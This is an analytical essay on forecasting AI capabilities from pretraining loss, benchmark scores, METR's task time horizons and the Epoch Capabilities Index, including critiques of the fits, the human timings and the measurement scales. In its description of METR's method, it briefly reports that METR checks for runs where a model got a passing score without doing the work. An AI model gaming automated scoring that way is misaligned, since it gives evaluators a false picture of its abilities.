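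Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict from loss, as Schaeffer and a larger group explained in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). The score depends on whether the model gives the right option a higher probability than each wrong one, but the loss on the right answer measures only the right option's probability. A model may raise that probability from 30% to 35%, which lowers its loss. If the probability of the most tempting wrong option rises from 25% to 40% at the same time, the model's answer changes from correct to incorrect.

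### From loss to benchmark scores

Averaging scores over many tasks removes some of the noise. Owen (2024), in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, extrapolated scores across a tenfold increase in compute. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average over a set of hard BIG-Bench tasks and 18 points for single tasks.

More recent results conflict on how widely this holds. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published data on how task scores change as loss falls. Only 39% of the cases closely followed the simple trend that such forecasts assume, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Krajewski and colleagues (2025) were much more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They predicted the logarithm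 of accuracy directly from compute instead of from loss, using models of up to 17 billion parameters, and found that a simple power law worked well on several popular benchmarks.

The two results conflict less than their titles suggest, because the experiments were set up differently. Krajewski's team trained its own models and held the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, much as OpenAI had kept its methods constant for GPT-4. Lourie's team pooled experiments that differed in more ways. A company forecasting its own next model is closer to the position of Krajewski's team, while someone forecasting the whole industry from published scores is closer to that of Lourie's team and has to allow for changes of method that no one has announced yet.

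Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made a forecast of that harder kind in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They first tested six methods on past data from 38 models. Then they used release dates to predict models' ratings in head-to-head comparisons, and those ratings to predict benchmark scores. In February 2025 they forecast that the best AI agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by the start of 2026. The best score Anthropic had reported by then was 80.9%, for Claude Opus 4.5. An error of about six points over most of a year is respectable, though the actual score could not have exceeded the forecast by more than 13 points.

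Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that scores usually follow an S-curve as compute grows, staying flat near zero, then rising steeply, then flattening again near the ceiling. Forecasting is hardest before the steep part, because many curves fit a few low scores about equally well. Near the ceiling, forecasting is easy but not very informative. Most benchmarks become saturated within years or even months, meaning that the best models score close to the ceiling.

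When a benchmark saturates, researchers write a harder one with scores on a different scale, so each record is cut short and the trend starts again from a single point. The 2025 Second Thoughts essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody could forecast how the AI models of 2027 would score on suitably difficult tests, because nobody had written those tests yet.

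### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, reported on a contest he had commissioned to see how well people could predict AI benchmark scores. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for cash prizes by giving probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, tested language models. MATH is a set of 12,500 problems from mathematics competitions for school students. The other two tested whether AI could recognise actions in videos and whether image classifiers could withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

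| Benchmark | Best score when forecasters began | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | about 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% |

The forecasters had not expected a model to pass 50% on MATH until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly fast. Google's Minerva passed 50% at the end of June 2022, and Chinchilla achieved the MMLU result. In *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), he reported that two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Progress on resisting attacks was slower than they had predicted, so they had not underestimated progress in every area. Steinhardt thought they had still done better than he would have, and probably better than most machine-learning researchers.

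Steinhardt and the crowd on another platform, Metaculus, then published forecasts for June 2023. The best scores that year were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt judged that he and the Metaculus crowd did best and were well calibrated, although two results are little evidence of calibration. They had all seen the 2022 jump in scores before they made their forecasts. A 2022 tournament on existential risk also included questions about MATH and MMLU, and its forecasters mostly predicted scores that were too low.

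In 2021, a forecaster hoping to beat the crowd with a simple extrapolation had no series over time to extend. MATH was five months old and MMLU less than a year old, so neither had close to the five observations Armstrong sets as a minimum. But there were scores for models of different sizes. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced MATH in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. They got 5.4% from a version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9% from one with 1.5 billion, a gain of about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. They extended this trend and concluded that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%.

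Minerva had 540 billion parameters. For a model of that size, the same line gives about 10%, and an S-curve through the same two points gives just under 12%. Both forecasts are slightly worse than the crowd's 12.7%.

On MMLU, the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 26%, barely better than guessing among four options, and the 175-billion-parameter version scored 43.9%. Chinchilla used about 1.8 times as much compute as the larger version. A line through the two GPT-3 scores, plotted against the logarithm of compute, gives 48% for Chinchilla. The crowd's forecast of 57.1% was much closer to the actual score.

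So the obvious extrapolations do worse on both benchmarks, and the reason is clearest for MATH. Google's team further trained an existing language model on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. They had it write out its reasoning, then sampled many answers to each problem and took the most common one. Without that vote, the model scored 33.6%. The regression on size included none of these steps as variables, and no one could have estimated from the GPT-2 scores how much they would add.

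A less obvious extrapolation, from progress on an earlier benchmark, does better. The best score on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, rose from 71.5 at its release in May 2019 to 90.3 by January 2021, a gain of about 11 points a year. Assuming the same pace from each new benchmark's publication gives forecasts of about 64% for MMLU and 22% for MATH. Both are closer than the crowd's forecasts, and the MMLU figure is quite close to the actual score, but the MATH figure is 28 points too low. I also picked SuperGLUE knowing the results, and an earlier benchmark with slower progress would have given a worse forecast.

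### What loss leaves out

By late 2026 the question had become practical. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed perplexity as a common measure for AI developers. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity is the loss. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A later OpenAI statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ", to be used alongside other tests.

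Pachocki bases his case on what models could do as their loss fell. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation; GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in writing; and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses are not comparable with Chinchilla's 1.97 because OpenAI measures them on its own code, which is more predictable than ordinary text. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees that loss has held up remarkably well as a measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

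Here again, a model's loss does not predict which abilities it will have. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these values. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70 but says he does not know what they will be. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts the account of the mathematics but questions how much of it the lower loss caused, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

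The published losses suggest that models often improved for reasons other than lower loss. thezvi notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A forecast of abilities based on loss alone would have predicted very little progress over that period, but the models improved enormously.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling law, made the point with figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems and completing tasks. He compared the losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score estimated from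 many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his numbers for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. Of GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below both o1 and o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

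Loss can still be useful for predicting scores despite these figures. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both came before OpenAI applied large-scale reinforcement learning to its main models, or stood apart from that work, and of those two, the model with lower loss scored higher. The regression leaves out the amount of reinforcement learning. A forecaster could add it, but would need records from many models, and developers publish very little about it. Pachocki acknowledges the same weakness, noting that letting a model reason in writing before it answers makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity.

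Comparing different developers' models is harder still, because developers use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft could report a comparable loss of 0.819 for MAI-2 only because it had access to OpenAI's test data and used the same tokens. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a more basic objection from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

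Even the trend in loss over time has been unstable. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the old rate but takes about 11 months at the new one. Pachocki attributes most of the change to long-term research and investment in compute. A scaling law could have allowed for the extra compute if someone had known it was coming, but better training methods change the law's constants, and the new constants can't be estimated from the old models.

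No one knows how much further the loss can fall, either. Pachocki says the floor for OpenAI's data is unknown, and expects that as the loss approaches it, each small improvement in loss will bring a larger gain in ability. This floor is E in the formula, and the two fits to Hoffmann's experiments put it at 1.69 and 1.82. The difference of 0.12 is nearly as large as the drop in loss from GPT-4 to the model that began solving open problems in mathematics.

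## The trend in the length of task that AI can complete

Because benchmarks saturate quickly, the evaluation group METR tried to put easy and hard tasks on one scale by timing how long each takes a skilled human. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In March 2025 METR reported that the longest 50% horizon was about 50 minutes and had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Extending this trend is ordinary time-series extrapolation, like forecasting the price of solar panels. Unlike a price, which can be observed directly, a time horizon is estimated with a statistical model, and much of the dispute is about that model.

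### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as identifying which of four file names is a shell script. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, writing a script to convert a data file takes 56 minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. The longest tasks take about 30 hours.

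1. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock. The first study used over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two.
2. Each model attempts the same tasks, and a program scores the results. METR now runs every task six times and checks for runs in which the model got a passing score without doing the work.
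3. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to its success rate against the logarithm of human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.
4. METR regresses the logarithm of the horizon on the models' release dates. In base 2, a slope of 1/7 per month means a doubling every seven months.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) writes the curve in step 3 as

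P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half. Under this formula, a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86 has an 80% chance of completing a 12-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a five-hour one. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap, with 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

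A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans two hours, and models usually finish them much faster. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page the group updates as it tests new models, reports a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

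### The record so far

The seven-month figure came from 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025. Kwa and colleagues checked it by dropping the very short tasks and using only models since 2023, which changed the growth rate by no more than 11%. They also noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. Extending the trend, they expected a horizon of a working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Growing from 50 minutes to 167 hours takes about 7.6 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, that would take 53 months and end in August 2029. At one every four months, it would take less than 31 months and end in autumn 2027, a year before their range begins.

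In January 2026, METR (2026) revised the measure with a larger set of 228 tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals. On the revised set, the trend since 2023 was about 20% faster, with a doubling time of just over four months. The two versions share 155 tasks, by the count in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate task sets would be.

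The following table shows the time horizons of some of the leading models. Most come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and the one for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

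| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4.4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 2.3 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (measured) | roughly 16 hours | |

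The last column shows why two models are too few to infer a trend from. METR also revises its estimates after publication. It first estimated GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, and the three hours in the table reflects the newer task set. It first estimated Opus 4.6 at 14 hours 30 minutes, then lowered the figure to about 12 hours after finding a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps the fitted curves from becoming too extreme.

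METR published fewer time horizons after Mythos Preview. In August 2026 its page still had none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take humans far longer than the old ones. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, and progress was strongest on tasks where a program can check the answer.

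### How forecasts from the trend have done

Later models provide an out-of-sample test of the seven-month trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50-minute horizon. Doubling that every seven months gives about two hours for November 2025 and 2.7 hours for February 2026. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, released in those months, had horizons of 4.8 and 12 hours, so the forecast was too low by factors of 2.4 and 4.4. Doubling every four months gives 4.0 and 6.7 hours, which is much closer. Kwa and colleagues had seen signs of this faster pace, but in early 2025 the evidence came from only a few models, so forecasters had good reason to prefer the longer record.

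Some forecasts erred in the opposite direction. The scenario *AI 2027* included a curve that steepens over time, partly to reflect the expectation that AI would speed up AI research. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, read that curve as implying an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes, and the commenter doubted that any model would do eight times better in 2025. None did. Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, so the curve was too high by a factor of nine. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was about twice as long as METR's first figure for GPT-5, but a forecaster who followed the 80% series that December would have seen progress almost stall. Yet Mythos Preview reached four hours in the first half of 2026, within about five months of the date on the curve, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

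Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made her prediction for 2026 in the middle of January. The best measured horizon was then about five hours. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. She started from the long-run trend and raised the result somewhat because recent progress might have been faster. Opus 4.5 had come out in late November, so the forecast covered about 13 months of progress:

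- With a doubling every seven months, 5 × 2^(13/7) is about 18 hours.
- With a doubling every four months, 5 × 2^(13/4) is about 48 hours.

Her median implies a doubling every 5.7 months, and her 80th percentile every 4.3 months. So the faster of the two trends, which METR's revision supported two weeks later, was outside the range she gave. Forecasters using this chart disagree mostly because they fit different years.

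By early March, Cotra (2026) had given up on her forecast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the exact figure literally, but she no longer found it plausible that models would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months. Her new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every three months from the original five hours. She also pointed to agents that had written a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. Those projects had unusually precise specifications, and she thought the horizon on such tasks already exceeded 100 hours.

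Mythos Preview passed Cotra's 20th percentile in May. Naam reports an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most capable models available in November could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that is comparable with METR's 50% horizon, the outcome falls in the upper part of Cotra's January range and far short of her March guess. But Todd converted scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index into hours rather than testing the models on long tasks. One rule of thumb for such conversions is that the 80% horizon doubles with about every five index points. That rule comes from models METR had already measured, so using one like it to check forecasts against newer models requires another extrapolation, that the relationship continues.

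### Why the intervals widen

The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the lower end. METR can precisely estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time only if the model fails enough tasks. Cotra counts 19 software tasks in the set that would take a human more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

Suppose METR had ten tasks of 16 hours each, and each model's curve had the slope of 0.86 from the earlier example. A model with a 16-hour horizon should solve about five of them, and one with a 64-hour horizon should solve seven or eight. But the count can easily change by one or two depending on which tasks happen to suit the model, so ten tasks can hardly distinguish two models whose horizons differ by a factor of four. The problem is much smaller for models with shorter horizons, because there are many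 tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon.

Running each task more times adds little information. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that when a model attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. METR's curve would have predicted about 60% if the runs had been independent. A sixth attempt at a task the model has already solved five times is therefore very weak evidence of whether it can solve a different task of the same length.

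Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise. The first interval for Opus 4.5 extended beyond 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. On the enlarged set, Metavert gives an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours, with a nearly identical central estimate. But newer models were already approaching the set's limit a month after its release, when METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described it as nearly saturated. Long tasks are also slow to calibrate, since one human attempt can take most of a working week. When METR revised the set, it had human timings for only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

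Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact. That is true of the Opus 4.6 figure alone. But the evidence for a doubling time closer to four months than seven is stronger, because it includes models from 2024 and 2025 whose horizons are well within the range of task lengths tested.

### Exponential growth and S-curves

An exponential has no ceiling. Many quantities grow exponentially at first and then level off, following the same logistic shape that METR uses for success rates, here with time on the horizontal axis. Early on, an S-curve and an exponential are almost the same curve. In this invented example, the exponential starts at four minutes and doubles every seven months, and the two S-curves have the same initial growth but ceilings of 16 and 64 hours:

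| Months | Exponential | S-curve, 64-hour ceiling | S-curve, 16-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 14 | 16 minutes | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 28 | 64 minutes | 63 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 42 | 4.3 hours | 4.0 hours | 3.4 hours |
| 56 | 17 hours | 13 hours | 8 hours |
| 70 | 68 hours | 33 hours | 13 hours |

After 42 months, the lowest and highest values differ by less than an hour. The interval for Opus 4.5, which had a similar horizon, was almost eight hours wide. A forecaster with data up to that point could fit any of the three curves, but their forecasts for month 70 differ by a factor of five.

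METR says it did not fit an S-curve partly because the data show no slowdown, and when a fit uses only the left side of an S-curve, tiny changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. Kwa and colleagues compared the exponential with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which steepens until it becomes infinite at a finite date. For models up to March 2025, the exponential fitted much better than either. This supports exponential growth over that period but cannot exclude a ceiling above the data.

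In early 2026, a preprint from the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and found that the inflection point, after which growth slows, had already passed. It presented the fit mainly to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were. A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling, so if the horizon in hours had passed that point when the best models stood at five or six hours, it should level off below about 12. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours that February, and Mythos Preview exceeded that ceiling in the spring, at about 16 hours.

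The interval for Opus 4.6 was too wide for its score alone to rule out the curve. But that score, the Mythos Preview result and METR's November finding that growth on checkable tasks was still exponential together make a strong case against an inflection in 2025. An S-curve with a higher ceiling remains possible. The preprint was right that the data allow an S-curve, but they allow so many that the position of the bend has to come from knowledge of what limits progress, such as the supply of chips or of training tasks.

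### The people and the tasks behind the scale

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. Both objections apply whichever curve is fitted. He concludes that the benchmark indicates almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

METR concedes much of the first objection. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, involve no other people, and are ones where mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 such features of "messiness" and rated their longer tasks on them. Models did worse on the messier tasks, after allowing for length, but performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. METR later found similar exponential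 trends in other domains, though the horizons were of very different lengths. This is a reasonable defence of the growth rate for the kinds of task METR could score, but a weaker one for work that no program can score. In the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The next section considers whether time horizons match the work people actually do.

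The second objection concerns the human times that define the scale. Nguyen and Fithian report that people made about four attempts at a typical task, and for 29% of tasks METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead. In the original study, only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and the study left out failures when it calculated a task's length. METR describes its testers as skilled professionals averaging about five years' experience, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It agrees that the times are probably too long for someone who knows the project well. When Kwa and colleagues compared people working on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor eight hours might therefore take a maintainer between 27 and 96 minutes.

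Errors of this kind can greatly change the level of the trend without changing its slope. If every human time is too long by a factor of ten, every horizon is too, and on a log scale every point on the line moves up by the same distance. The doubling time stays the same. If it is seven months, correcting the error would delay the date at which models reach a month-long task by about 23 months.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how uncertainty in the time humans take to complete the tasks affects the results. Carrying that uncertainty through the whole calculation changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable, rising by 28–47% when failed human attempts were taken into account. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

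The test did not cover one possible bias. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the error would grow with length. Suppose the measured times are correct at one minute but half the true length at 16 hours. A measured rise from one minute to 16 hours would then really be a rise to 32 hours, or 10.9 doublings instead of 9.9, and a seven-month doubling time would become 6.4 months. The effect is modest because the record covers a large range. Over a measured rise from one hour to 16 hours, which is only four doublings, the same error would shorten a four-month doubling time to 3.2 months. Errors in timing long tasks therefore affect the recent trend most, and that trend matters most for forecasts.

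### A flat stretch in the scale

METR's logistic curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required only that it never fall as tasks get longer. In a second version, they also estimated a separate difficulty for each task using item-response theory, which exam boards use to estimate question difficulty and student ability together.

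To compare the methods, they divided the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups, fitted each method to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth. Both of their versions predicted more accurately than METR-style curves on all 12 measures, although for most individual models the difference was too small to distinguish from noise.

The new curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI, even though the longest take a human 15 times as long as the shortest. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. The re-analysis substantially changes the horizon estimates for six models from around the time of GPT-4, some by more than METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and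 new curves are almost the same.

The upward trend seems to hold despite this problem. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a general ability score for each model, which uses its results on every task and does not depend on converting difficulty back into minutes. After rescaling, these scores accounted for 99.6% of the variation in METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's horizons matched these scores more closely than they matched the re-estimated horizons. The steady rise therefore seems to reflect a real improvement in the models' ability on these tasks, although the conversion to minutes is unreliable along part of the scale. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and their fits do not use release dates.

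The more serious problem for a forecast is that tasks of 100 or 1,000 hours, which are above the measured range, may not continue the pattern of tasks up to 30 hours. If the curve has another flat stretch there, a small improvement in ability could raise the horizon from days to months. If the curve is steep there, the horizon could stall while models keep improving at the same pace.

Cotra gives a reason to expect a flat stretch. It is almost impossible to divide a one-hour debugging job among several people, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to divide, and splitting it up may even help. She compares such projects to a school test with a hundred questions, which amounts to a hundred 30-second tasks. If all long software projects were like that, models that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing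 others. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

METR's definition counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one thousand-hour task. Real projects fall somewhere between such a set and a single indivisible problem. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring long tasks by how many days a large team would need instead of how many hours one person would. That would change the scale, and therefore the forecast of when AI can do a month's work.

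## What rising test scores say about real work

METR's scale depends on people timing the tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, uses only benchmark scores and covers much more than software. It gives each model one number, and the best models' scores have risen in a nearly straight line over time. That line is easy to extend, but the index measures test performance, and until 2026 there was little detailed data on how often AI succeeds at the tasks people actually give it.

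### How the index joins benchmarks

Ho and colleagues use one formula for every model and every benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function that METR fits to success rates. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how sharply scores rise as models pass that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

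The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues choose them by giving WinoGrande, an older and fairly easy test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale their regression puts GPT-4 at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The last column below shows what the formula predicts for an invented harder test with a difficulty of 2.3 and a slope of 4:

| Model | Capability | Predicted score, WinoGrande | Predicted score, harder test |
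|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 83% | 6% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 89% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 80% |

The two steps in capability are about equal, but the first adds six points on WinoGrande and 24 on the harder test, while the second adds four points on WinoGrande and 50 on the harder test.

Reversing the formula gives a model's capability from its score. A new model that scored 60% on the harder test would have a capability of 2.3 + 0.405/4, or 2.40, even if nobody had ever run it on WinoGrande. Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so the regression estimates them together with the capabilities, using 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It can put old and new tests on the same scale because some models took both.

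### Epoch's line to 2028

The fit does not use release dates, yet the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues extended this line by three years and projected a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028. The gain over those three years is 1.65 in their text but 1.8 in their chart.

To give the number some meaning, they related it to METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that have both measures and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation:

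horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The reported horizon for October 2028 is 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The 17-week figure is best treated as rough. For an input of 4.4, the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 48 working weeks of 40 hours, or 11 weeks around the clock. The small difference on the index between a gain of 1.65 and one of 1.8 changes the result in hours by a factor of 1.7.

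Ho and colleagues call the forecast naive. It leaves out what drives the trend, so it would miss slower growth in computing power or a speed-up from AI that helps with research. It also reduces each model's performance to one number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. The underlying benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, are often unrealistic, and cover only part of economically valuable work.

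A year later the slope seems to have held. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives Epoch's estimate as 14 points a year since late 2024, in the larger units of the public index, and OpenAI's own estimate as 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By the rule of thumb that five points double the time horizon, it doubles every 4.3 months at Epoch's rate and every 3.7 months at OpenAI's. Ho and colleagues' formula gives a doubling time of 4.1 months for the original slope.

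### The missing y-axis

In August 2026 Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argued that no measure of AI has steps of known size. Degrees Celsius do: going from 1° to 2° is the same amount of warming as going from 20° to 21°. Nobody can say the same of a benchmark score, an index point or an hour of time horizon. Ho and colleagues' own formulas illustrate the problem. Suppose a developer's best model starts level with GPT-4 and gains exactly 0.55 a year:

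| Year | Capability | Score on WinoGrande | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 83% | 4 minutes |
| 1 | 2.15 | 90% | 29 minutes |
| 2 | 2.70 | 94% | 3.6 hours |
| 3 | 3.25 | 96% | 28 hours |

Progress slows down on WinoGrande, stays steady on the index and explodes in hours, although each row describes a single model.

The index isn't neutral, because its equal steps come from the assumption that scores follow an S-curve, and other curves fit about as well. Lewis admits that this matters little for the overall picture, since even a plain ranking of the models correlates at about 0.97 with their index scores. A worse problem is that the tests change along with the models. If new benchmarks are more sensitive to small differences in ability, steady progress can look like acceleration. The regression can separate the two only under the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the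 same shape, apart from being shifted and stretched.

Lewis applies this to 2024, when growth on the index roughly doubled, from 0.35 to 0.69 a year, and METR's time horizons also began to rise faster. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and many of them test the step-by-step reasoning that new models had just learned to do. METR's task set similarly shifts from very short tasks to longer ones, and the best models reached that point at about the same time. The two changes, which forecasters tend to treat as confirming each other, may therefore both have occurred because researchers had started giving reasoning tests to reasoning models. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, since real acceleration would produce much the same pattern.

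Hours don't measure capability directly, even though they have a real zero and so look like the most solid of these units. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is more than twice that of Opus 4.5, so if hours measured capability, the step between those two versions would exceed all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. According to Lewis, the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, so a steady gain in ability shows up as exponential growth in hours. The horizon can also fall when a model does better. If someone edits the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed, its 50% horizon falls by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

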